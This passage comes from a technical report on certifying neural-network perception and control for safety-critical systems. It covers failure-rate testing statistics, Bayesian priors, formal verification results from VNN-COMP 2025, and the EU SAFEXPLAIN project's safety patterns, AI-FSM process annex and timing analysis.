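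Developers may not think of the most damaging doubts, so they also need independent people to challenge their work. SMIRK had separate verification engineers and formal reviews, but the engineers and reviewers all came from organizations in the same project. Three of the paper's authors decided together that two of the final requirement tests had passed. An independent assessor might have compared the limits in the requirements with those in the tests. Anyone can make this comparison because Borg and colleagues published their documents and detailed results.

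Reusing a pattern can also bring hidden assumptions into a new field. The SMIRK team adapted many of its requirements from a study of pedestrian detection at crossings, where people behave differently than on a country road. The team calculated braking distances at several speeds to check that the borrowed four-second collision warning suited SMIRK, but it didn't work out how many accidents the remaining errors would cause at the borrowed 93% accuracy. Developers who reuse a pattern should list every number and condition that comes with it and justify each one again for the new system.

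There is little evidence on whether patterns improve safety cases, as Gleirscher and Kugele's survey suggested. Reports on applying AMLAS show that teams can use its patterns and that the work can help them identify hazards and requirements, but none compares the result with a safety case written without the patterns. Paterson and colleagues are conducting further case studies, which they expect to give qualitative insights. A stronger test would be to give several teams the same system with known flaws, let only some of them use the patterns, and have independent assessors count the flaws each safety case reveals.

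## How can a network's failure rate or properties be demonstrated?

SMIRK's safety case doesn't show how many dangerous failures per hour to expect. Engineers can put a limit on that rate by running a network without failure for so long that a worse one would almost certainly have failed. This works for any network, but it takes longer as the permitted failure rate shrinks. Sometimes engineers can also prove mathematically that the network behaves as required for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried, but they first have to write the required behaviour as a formula.

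### How many hours without a failure?

Suppose a system has *λ* dangerous failures per hour on average, and engineers run it for *n* hours without seeing one. The probability of such a clean run is exp(−*λn*). For a claim with 95% confidence, they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

exp(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n* per hour, engineers would see *n* hours without a failure less than one time in 20. For a function that acts only when needed, they count demands instead of hours. After 30,000 encounters with pedestrians and no failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that the function fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters.

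| Target, in dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | One system running nonstop | 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (upper limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 300 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit of SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (upper limit of SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 82 years |
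| 10⁻⁹ (most critical aircraft functions) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 820 years |

These are the shortest possible tests. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the engineers would need 47 million hours to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷. The system also has to be much better than its target to be likely to pass. A system with a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ would fail at least once in 95% of 30-million-hour tests. To have a 90% chance of no failures, its true rate must be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, nearly 30 times lower than the claimed rate.

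A monitor does not shorten the testing, because the developers also have to show what share of the network's dangerous errors it catches. If it catches 99%, the network needs a rate of only 10⁻⁵ to reach 10⁻⁷ overall, and 300,000 hours of testing are enough to show that rate. But by the same rule, showing the 99% takes about 300 real errors, all caught by the monitor, and a network with a rate of 10⁻⁵ needs 30 million hours to make that many. Testing the whole system without separate credit for the monitor takes just as long, and the result is the same for any other coverage.

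The monitor therefore shortens the test only if the developers can show its coverage in some other way. They can do this by analysis for the warehouse cart, because its monitor compares the free distance with the stopping distance whatever error the network has made. They have no such analysis for a monitor that looks for unusual images.

### What has to be true for the rule to work

The test cases must come from real use, in the same proportions as they occur there. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses the software-engineering term "operational profile" for these proportions. A million customers who each drive for an hour a day could collect about 30 million hours in a month. If that month is July, the record contains no snow and few dark evenings, so the rule does not apply to driving in January.

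The cases must also be independent, so a pedestrian who stays in view for ten seconds counts as one encounter, not 100 images.

The network, the camera and the program that prepares the images must all stay fixed, because once any of them changes, an earlier failure-free run does not count as a run of the new system.

Finally, someone has to judge correctly whether the system failed, including the misses that a car can't log by itself. If the judging method finds only half of the failures, a clean record supports a bound of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. People can also disagree about the right answer, such as whether a dark shape at the edge of a wood is a person. Zhao and colleagues treat such disagreement as part of the error that no amount of training can remove. When the target is one failure in millions of encounters, a few wrong labels are enough to decide the result.

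### What simulation adds

Simulation produces encounters with pedestrians much faster than road testing does, and the pedestrian's true position is always available. Developers can also simulate scenes that would be too dangerous to stage.

Simulation helps most with rare conditions. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens at night in heavy rain. Collecting 100,000 of these on the road would take 100 million encounters. In a simulator, developers can generate all 100,000 directly, and if the system never fails, its failure rate in such conditions is below 3 in 100,000. Because only one encounter in 1,000 happens in these conditions, they would add at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per encounter to the overall failure rate.

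The calculation depends on how often heavy rain at night occurs and whether the network reacts to simulated rain as it does to real rain, and the simulator can't show either. Suppose 1 real encounter in 1,000 contains something the simulator doesn't model, such as a person carrying a large mirror or a reflection on a wet road. The system might fail in all of these encounters, so the developers can't claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even after a billion simulated encounters without a failure.

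Simulated tests are therefore good at finding failures and comparing two versions of a network. To claim a failure rate on real roads, the developers also need enough real encounters to check the simulator, including encounters in the rare conditions they wanted to simulate.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Unlike the 3/*n* rule, Bayesian inference can account for how carefully a network was developed. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify those probabilities. Zhao and colleagues warn that even seemingly neutral priors, such as one that makes all failure rates equally likely, add unjustified assumptions and can produce dangerously optimistic results.

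In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% confident that the detector fails in no more than 1 of 100,000 encounters". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

For a statement of this form, the worst case is easy to find. Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *ε*, and let *p* be the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to confirm. If the detector is good, the worst case is that its rate is exactly *ε*, because a clean run then counts least in its favour. If it is bad, the worst case is a rate just above *p*, because a clean run is then least able to expose it. After *n* encounters without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

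*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The table applies this to a target of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, with *ε* at 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The plain rule needs 30,000, so strong prior evidence can save most of the testing. But in the last row, the assessor starts out 95% confident and needs no test at all, which is dangerous because the result then depends entirely on whether that confidence is justified. The prior confidence also has to be in a failure rate lower than the target. If *ε* equals *p*, the worst-case confidence stays at *θ* no matter how long the system runs without failure.

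Zhao and colleagues want to derive the prior confidence from the work done at each stage of development, supplemented by expert judgement and records of similar networks. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established how much confidence most of this work justifies. Their method also assumes that demands are independent and that neither the network nor its operational profile changes. It suits releasing a system with restrictions and relaxing them as its failure-free record grows, provided the assessor fixed the prior before seeing that record.

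### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that a public authority could issue without inspecting a network's internals. The authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and a range of disturbances the network must withstand. The developer then checks whether the network stays within the failure limit.

The measurement uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies, for instance with added glare. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often such a score would exceed a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one class, such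 as images with pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average.

The certificate would guarantee, with the chosen confidence, that random disturbances of the stated kind rarely change a correct answer. It wouldn't bound how often the network misses pedestrians, because gRoMA leaves out every image that the network gets wrong even without a disturbance. A network that never recognizes wheelchair users could therefore still get a good result.

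Assuming a normal distribution is also a weak basis for estimating very low rates. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, while a sample of 1,000 scores usually reaches only a little beyond three. A test on those scores can't show that the distribution stays normal farther out. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the guarantee fails if the scores aren't normally distributed.

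A comparison cited in support of RoMA used small neural networks for aircraft, for which another program could calculate the exact probabilities. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of these and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. If the 1% means one percentage point, an error of that size would be ten million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl apply the proposal to automatic emergency braking, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. They divide this limit among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. The case study contains no measurements, and it doesn't convert failures per disturbed image into failures per hour. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't carry out the calculation. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it gives

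*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures directly would support the same claim after 4.6 billion images without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality needs far more because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. The two-step procedure, in which an authority sets the limit before the developer measures anything, is sensible for less demanding targets, but these formulas require too many images to certify 10⁻⁹ in practice.

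### How a verifier proves a property

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network. Most verifiers handle networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) explains that the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated range for which the output breaks the rule. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

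Suppose a tiny network calculates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway. Its input *x* runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge. One neuron calculates max(0, *x*), the other max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

A rough calculation isn't enough, because each neuron can output up to 1, which only shows that the sum is at most 2. The verifier can split the problem by the sign of *x*. If *x* is positive, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1. If *x* is negative, it is the other way round. The output stays within the limit in both cases, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

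A network with 300 neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ such cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as the main limit on the approach. Verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting by replacing each ReLU with straight-line bounds on its output. In the example, the first neuron's output never exceeds (1 + *x*)/2 and the second's never exceeds (1 − *x*)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without splitting. If the bounds are too loose to settle a larger problem, the verifier treats some neurons exactly or splits the problem further.

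The best-known early success was with ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A property might require that "no turn needed" never gets the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Because the inputs are measured quantities, engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on angles and speeds.

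*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, presented a verifier that could handle these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods allowed. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture for monitors. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, corrects the inconsistency as it goes, and splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary.

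Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three programs have since settled all 186 checks on these networks with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 checks and found a counterexample in the other 47. The counterexamples are useful too, because they show developers where the network goes wrong.

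### Why the general problem is hard

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but every known method for finding them can take exponential time in the worst case.

Here the known problem is whether a logical formula can be true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. "*a* or *b*" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*), which is 1 if at least one is true and 0 if neither is. The expression *a* − max(0, 2*a* − 1) is 0 only when *a* is exactly 0 or 1, so the property can use it to rule out values in between. Combining such expressions gives a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any logical formula can be true, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

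This describes the worst case. VNN-COMP 2025 included 100 networks built from formulas in this way, with up to 100 variables, and three programs solved all of them. Engineers can't count on the same result for their own network, and no verifier is guaranteed to give an answer before an approval deadline.

### What verifiers can handle

Seven teams completed the 2025 competition. The table gives some results for the winning program, α,β-CROWN. The people who propose the tests often leave out easy cases, so the shares in the table don't indicate how safe the networks are.

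| Network | Adjustable numbers | Property | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple machines | 1,000–4,000 | The machine stays in a safe region | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on the advice in stated situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays within a range or moves in the right direction | 39 | 23 | 0 |
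| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | The answer withstands small pixel changes | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | The answer withstands small pixel changes | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | The answer withstands changes to one or more pixels | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The largest network wasn't the hardest to verify, because some of its properties allowed only a few pixels to change. Difficulty depends on how many neurons could switch between zero and a positive output within the stated input range, which varies with the range as well as the network. VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026, so newer verifiers may do better.

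The machine controllers are especially relevant to safety functions. Their properties cover every state within fixed limits on quantities such as position and speed. A successful proof shows that the controller never takes the machine out of its safe region, a stronger result than the simulated checks of the pendulum's safe controller. But the proof relies on equations for how the machine moves, so engineers still have to show that these equations describe the real machine accurately enough.

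### Why nobody can prove "contains a pedestrian"

A verifier needs numerical conditions that define the input range. For ACAS Xu, these are limits on distances, angles and speeds. For a camera, the inputs are pixel values, and there is no formula for which pixel values show a pedestrian.

Engineers therefore prove robustness. They take one human-labelled image and allow every pixel to become slightly lighter or darker, usually within the same small limit. The verifier checks whether the network's answer stays the same for all the resulting images. For a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, the VNN-COMP property requires that at least one box still has the same object label with a sufficient score. α,β-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 cases.

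Such a proof covers far more images than any test could. YOLO's input in this benchmark has 8,112 numbers. If each can stay the same or go up or down by one increment, there are about 10³⁸⁷⁰ variants, but they all look like the same photograph. If a pedestrian in the photograph takes a step to the left, many pixels change by much more than the permitted amount, and the proof no longer applies.

The properties can also be too strict. The three traffic-sign networks recognize between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly, yet the verifier found a counterexample in 43 of 45 checks. A counterexample may be a pattern of pixel changes that no camera would produce. It shows that the network is fragile but does not measure how often it will fail on the road.

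Researchers have tried to specify more natural changes to the input. One benchmark moves the camera instead of changing the pixels freely, but only by up to about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another joins two networks. The first generates a picture of a car ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can then check whether the estimate is right for every distance in a range. This comes closest to a property such as "recognizes a car 20 metres ahead", but the proof covers only generated pictures and, as with a simulator, may not hold for real ones.

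Zhao and colleagues propose robustness proofs as prior evidence for conservative Bayesian inference. In their example, the inputs lie along a line, and proofs around known points cover, say, 99% of its length. If all inputs are equally likely and the answers at the known points are right, the error rate can't exceed 1%. The assessor then lowers the confidence in this bound, because the verifier may be faulty or a small change to an input may alter the right answer. With camera images, the regions around known photographs cover practically none of the possible images, so the same calculation would give a bound close to 100%. A more realistic claim is that the network is right and robust on a certain share of images from real roads. That share has to be estimated from a sample, so the 3/*n* rule limits how high a share the assessor can claim.

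### Can an assessor trust the verifier?

Verifiers are complicated programs and can be wrong. The VNN-COMP 2025 competition included 50 checks with hidden counterexamples, so none of the properties held. One verifier reported 12 of them as proven, and another reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the checks. The competition also revealed counterexamples that violated the property on one computer but not on another, because the two computers rounded numbers differently.

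A proof about the trained network therefore doesn't automatically hold for the converted version in the car. Developers should repeat the proof on that version with a verifier that allows for rounding. They can also have the verifier produce a certificate of the proof. In the kind that Gokavarapu describes, the certificate is a list of multipliers for the inequalities that a counterexample would have to satisfy. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −1, so no counterexample exists. A short program can check this sum with exact fractions, so the assessor doesn't have to trust the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs of this kind as a long-term goal for the competition.

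### After retraining or a change of surroundings

When developers retrain a network, the count of failure-free hours starts again at zero. To demonstrate a target of 10⁻⁷, even a supplier with 1,000 test cars would need eight years for each new version. The old record may serve as prior evidence if the two versions are similar, and Zhao and colleagues point to an extension of their method for failure rates that change. But the assessor then needs a reason to believe the new network isn't worse.

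Retraining also invalidates a proof, but renewing the proof takes much less work. The developers run the verifier on the new weights to check the same property. At less than two minutes per check, the 186 ACAS Xu checks take about six hours at most. Levy and Perl's certificate is also quick to repeat in principle, because it needs only a new sample under the same limits.

A proof about ACAS Xu remains valid when air traffic increases, because it already covers every situation in its range. Robustness proofs for the pedestrian detector also remain mathematically true when the surroundings change, but they concern photographs from the old surroundings. Levy and Perl's certificate becomes invalid if conditions move outside those tested.

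Developers can sometimes reuse test results when the mix of operating conditions changes, if they measured the failure rate in each condition separately. Suppose the detector fails in 1 of 100,000 encounters by day and in 1 of 1,000 at dusk, and 1% of encounters happen at dusk. The overall rate is about 1 in 50,000. If the car moves to a region where 10% of encounters happen at dusk, the rate rises to about 1 in 9,200. The developers can calculate this without new tests as long as dusk looks the same in both places. They would have to test again for a new camera or an unfamiliar kind of clothing, because they have no measured rate for either.

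### Which integrity levels are within reach?

For a perception network, testing alone can plausibly support the failure rate for SIL 1, and for SIL 2 if the supplier has a large fleet and a reliable way to recognize failures. SIL 3 would require tens of millions of hours of operation in which failures are correctly identified, and the network would have to go without updates for years unless the supplier can collect those hours from customers' cars. Testing alone cannot demonstrate the rates required for SIL 4 or the 10⁻⁹ required in aviation. Proof alone cannot support any level for such a network, because the property that matters cannot be written as a formula.

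For a small network with measured inputs, a proof could support even the highest levels, but only for the properties proved. The ten ACAS Xu properties don't specify the right advice for every situation, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice. The developers would need a complete set of properties, a trustworthy verifier and separate evidence for the sensors and the processor.

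These judgements concern only the failure rate. Neither a long clean record nor a proof removes IEC 61508's requirements for the development process.

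## How did the SAFEXPLAIN project join patterns, stages and evidence?

A developer who wants to certify a pedestrian detector needs an architecture, a development process and measurements that fit together, but most research deals with only one of these. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded research project, worked on all three from October 2022 to September 2025, for cars, trains and spacecraft. It also set out to develop a different safety pattern for each degree of reliance on the neural network, which probably makes it the fullest attempt so far to join patterns, stages and evidence.

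The project had six partners. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinated it and worked on the computing platform. According to AIODP, a European website for AI research, the Spanish research centre IKERLAN contributed expertise in functional safety and railways, and the Swedish institute RISE contributed expertise in AI. The other three partners were companies. NavInfo Europe was responsible for the car case, AIKO was responsible for the space case, and exida Development supplied an industrial toolset and certification experts.

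*Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, the project's entry in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, lists the partners' two main promises. First, they would build networks with end-to-end traceability and ways to tell whether a prediction can be trusted. Second, they would devise "increasingly complex" safety patterns for different usage levels, so that developers could use deep learning for any function of a critical autonomous system. The second promise goes well beyond what monitors and redundant networks have achieved for perception. The partners wrote most of the public accounts of the results, so claims of success are usually their own.

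### Three levels of reliance

Halfway through the project, in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the partners described three roles for a network. It can provide complementary safety-related information, intervene in the system's safety management, or implement the safety function itself. The table applies these roles to pedestrian braking. Its last two columns follow from the usual rules for assigning integrity levels.

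| Role of the network | In the car | Parts that need the full integrity level | Reaction when the network fails a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary information | A radar brake works alone, and the network labels the obstacle on the driver's display | The radar brake, and the partition that keeps the network from disturbing it | Remove the label |
| Intervention in safety management | The network and the radar both influence the decision to brake | The checks, the decision logic and the fallback | Ignore the network, rely on the radar and slow down |
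| The safety function itself | Only the network looks for pedestrians | The network and everything between the camera and the brakes | Slow down or stop, because nothing else can find a pedestrian |

Under TR 5469, the second and third roles would normally both fall under usage level A1. SAFEXPLAIN separates them. The difference matters to an assessor because developers can use the fallback as part of their evidence in the second role, but have to show that the network alone is good enough in the third.

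As with the usage levels, though, the role depends on the hazard. Radar often has trouble detecting a person standing beside a parked car, because the metal reflects much more strongly than the person. A car that fits the second row in most situations may therefore fit the third row in the most dangerous ones.

### The pattern in which the network has influence

According to CORDIS's summary, the deliverable *DL safety architectural patterns and platform* analyses recurring safety problems of deep learning and defines patterns based on existing standards and current initiatives. The partners tailored these patterns to the project's computing platform. By March 2024 they had applied some of them to an internal example, which they used to prepare the three industrial cases.

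The demonstrations concentrate on the middle role. *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (insideHPC, 2025), which reproduces a BSC announcement, describes a pattern in which AI influences decisions but doesn't determine them alone. AIKO calls the pattern in its docking system "Safety Pattern 2", and the description matches the middle role.

When SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released its middleware, the software layer that connects these components, the package included a supervision block, a decision function, diagnostics and monitoring, and safety control. In a pedestrian brake, they could work together like this:

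- The diagnostics check the equipment, for instance whether each image arrives on time.
- The network turns the image into boxes around presumed pedestrians.
- The supervision block estimates whether those boxes deserve trust.
- The decision function combines the boxes, the estimate and the radar's measurements into a braking command.
- The safety control checks whether the car can continue safely and otherwise triggers a safe reaction.

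A network failure then reaches the brakes only if the supervision block accepts it and neither the decision function nor the safety control corrects it. The decision function and safety control can be short, ordinary programs, which developers can build to the full integrity level under existing standards. The supervision block is harder, because it has to check the network's output without having the correct answer to compare it with.

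CORDIS lists three questions for this judgement. Does the input differ from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system trained only on people? If the input does resemble the training data, can the model make a reliable prediction? And does the input contain enough information, or do several objects overlap so much that no model could separate them? Developers can often deal with the first two problems by collecting more images and retraining. More training can't help a model detect a person completely hidden behind another, so the third problem calls for another sensor or a lower speed.

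The software library DLLib contains tools for these checks. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) describes the library's anomaly detectors, which examine the network's input, output and internal values. They are variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress typical data and reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the data probably differ from the training set. The library also includes ensembles, the altered-image redundancy that Caro, Brando and Abella developed, and a lightweight model that works from image features and can replace a deep detector.

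Unlike a score attached to each box, a check on the whole image can raise an alarm even if the network has drawn no box. It works for thick fog or a smeared lens, but a man in a dark coat may not trigger it, since most of the image shows an ordinary road. The autoencoders are also learned, so they raise the problem of certifying a learned monitor again. They may also reject unfamiliar people, as SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected the construction worker.

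Project members also studied how to make such checks more informative. CORDIS lists *Retrospective Uncertainties for Deep Models using Vine Copulas* (2023), on adding uncertainty estimates to a network after training. That would suit a frozen network, whose weights the developers don't want to change. CORDIS also lists *Differentiating Adversial Attacks from Natural Sensory Anomalies in Object Detection* (2025), on telling deliberate attacks from natural disturbances. The two need different responses, because a car can clean a dirty lens and carry on, but cleaning doesn't help if someone has put a misleading pattern on a road sign.

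### AI-FSM, an annex to existing procedures

Functional safety management is the set of procedures a company's teams follow to plan, carry out, document and review each step of safety work. Many suppliers already have such procedures, built around the V-model. With a completely new process for AI, they would have to run two systems side by side.

SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) adds an annex to the procedures a company already uses. The annex keeps the V-model as its basis and adds steps, actions and technical considerations for the phases that involve AI. Javier Fernández, Irune Agirre and colleagues presented it at a workshop in 2024. According to HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*, such additions are needed as soon as AI implements a safety requirement, because AI development conflicts directly with traditional safety processes.

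The life cycle covers choosing the training and validation data, training the network, and operating it, three kinds of work that have no counterpart in hand-written software. An earlier deliverable, *Safety lifecycle considerations*, had selected two groups of safety techniques and restrictions, one for specifying, designing and implementing deep-learning software and one for verifying and validating it. The table shows what a team building a pedestrian detector would have to decide and record in each phase.

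| Phase | Questions for the pedestrian detector | Record an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which people, clothes, light and weather must the images include? | Data requirements, origin of the images, results of label checks |
| Training | Why this type of network, and why did training stop when it did? | Settings, log of training runs, results on validation images |
| Inference | Does the installed network give the same answers, in time, and what happens when a check fails? | Comparison with the trained version, timing measurements, tests of the safe reaction |

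An annex can make a team ask these questions at the right time, but it can't determine how many kinds of clothing are enough.

AI-FSM overlaps with AMLAS, whose stages also cover data, learning and deployment. But AMLAS begins with the claims a safety case has to support, while AI-FSM begins with the procedures a company already follows. A supplier could use the annex to organize the work and the AMLAS patterns to build a safety argument from the results. One SAFEXPLAIN deliverable also contains the project's own early arguments and requirements on whether a network can be specified, explained, traced and made robust.

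The project's work on explanations approached the same problem starting from the AI methods. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls these methods the bottom-up part, which fills in the framework provided by AI-FSM, the top-down part. The methods have to satisfy specific requirements in that framework. For instance, if the annex requires a way to recognize unsuitable images, the AI specialists have to supply a method that works on images from the actual camera. An assessor should look most closely at whether the methods satisfy these requirements, because a process can require a check that no available method performs well enough.

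The same gap exists in the software. DLLib includes a layered library, DLETLIB, for building deep-learning components in line with standards such as ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. It can make the program that runs the network traceable, so that a reviewer can find the requirement behind each function, but it doesn't do this for the network's weights.

The partners published AI-FSM under a licence that excludes commercial use, so a supplier who wants to adapt the documents for a product would probably need their permission.

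### Predictable running times on a fast chip

Even a correct detection is useless if it arrives after the car should have braked. Traditional safety processors are predictable but too slow for large networks, which need faster, more complicated chips. SAFEXPLAIN chose NVIDIA Orin, which combines ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor. These share memory, so one program can delay another, and the same calculation takes longer on some runs than on others.

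*SAFEXPLAIN* (Abella, Perez and colleagues, 2023) proposed that engineers first configure the platform to be as deterministic as possible, for example by reserving cores or memory for the safety function. They then use probabilistic timing analysis for the variation that remains. By March 2024 the partners had analysed Orin, found suitable configurations and, according to CORDIS, laid the basis for real-time guarantees.

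Separating programs on the chip also saves certification work. BSC expected it to let each application be certified to its own integrity level, so a music player wouldn't have to meet the level required for the brakes.

Probabilistic timing analysis estimates how likely a run is to exceed a deadline, even if none of the measured runs did. Engineers measure many runs and look only at the slowest ones, those longer than a threshold *u*. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, often describes how these slow runs tail off:

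P(*T* > *t*) ≈ *q*[1 + *ξ*(*t* − *u*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *T* is the running time and *q* is the share of runs that take longer than *u*. The scale *σ* reflects how far those runs typically exceed *u*, and *ξ* describes how slowly the tail shrinks. As *ξ* approaches 0, the formula becomes *q* exp(−(*t* − *u*)/*σ*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pedestrian detector must finish each image within 100 milliseconds. One run in 100 takes longer than 60 milliseconds, and those runs exceed 60 milliseconds by an average of 2 milliseconds. The estimate then depends heavily on *ξ*.

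| *ξ* | Chance that one image is late | Average time between late images, at 10 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.3 million hours |
| 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4,900 hours |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 340 hours |

All three cases have the same share of slow runs and the same average excess, but images are late about 4,000 times as often in the last case as in the first. An assessor therefore needs to know how the engineers estimated *ξ* and how uncertain the estimate is.

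Tests can also miss rare disturbances. If a background task delays one image in 100,000 beyond the deadline, a test of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no such delay. In the car, an image would be late about every three hours. *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation* (2025), by Manau, Vilardell and colleagues, addresses slow runs that barely show up in a sample. pWCET stands for probabilistic worst-case execution time. CORDIS also lists a paper from the same year on timing estimates when testing is constrained.

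Timing evidence is much easier to collect than evidence of accuracy, because nobody has to label the results and a single device that processes 10 images a second produces 864,000 measurements a day. Much of the evidence can also remain valid after retraining, because new weights usually leave the number of calculations unchanged. One exception is the last step of many detectors, which removes duplicate boxes and can take longer in a crowded scene. The measurements must include such scenes, along with the heaviest load that other programs can put on the chip.

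Engineers also have to convert the probability that a single image is late into a probability of dangerous failure. One late image matters little, but a background task that delays one image may also delay the next five. As with missed detections, engineers need to know how often several images in a row are late. For the pendulum controller of Nesti and colleagues, which had almost no time to spare, this kind of analysis would be more useful than the measured maximum.

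AIODP's *Putting it together* (2025) presents the complete platform as modular software that complies with AI-FSM by design. The middleware runs on ROS 2, an open-source framework common in robotics. For a product, a supplier would need evidence for every layer beneath the project's own compliant modules, or proof that a fault there can't prevent the safe reaction.

### The Core Demo and the docking case

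The Core Demo combines the pieces in a small system. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) announced it for a webinar in June 2025, with one toy example each from cars, rail and space. A developer can replace the network or a check and keep the rest, as a reusable pattern should allow, but has to measure the checks again after every replacement.

| Case | Task of the AI | Published result |
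|---|---|---|
| Space | Estimate the position and orientation of a satellite during docking | The system detected every anomaly injected in a live simulation |
| Car | Support assisted braking | The partners ported it to Orin and built a toy version |
| Rail | Help detect anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics | The partners ported it to Orin and built a toy version |

The partners have described the space case in the most detail. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a spacecraft that approaches another satellite autonomously. A neural network uses greyscale camera images to estimate the satellite's position and orientation, which the spacecraft needs to steer. The system ran on an Orin AGX computer and combined redundancy, diagnostics and supervision.

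At the project's final event, AIKO simulated a docking approach and introduced sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate changes to the model. AIKO reports that the diagnostics detected every injected anomaly while the safety control kept checking whether docking was still feasible. It concludes that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality".

The demonstration supports a narrower conclusion. AIKO gives neither the number of anomalies nor the false alarm rate. If there were three anomalies, one of each kind, and the monitor caught them all, it could still miss as many as 63% of such anomalies, at 95% confidence. The three kinds also differ in difficulty. A simple program can detect a late image from its time stamp, but it can't detect a wrong position estimate that way when the image is clear and on time. A test of the monitor's coverage would have to include position errors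 that occur without any deliberate disturbance.

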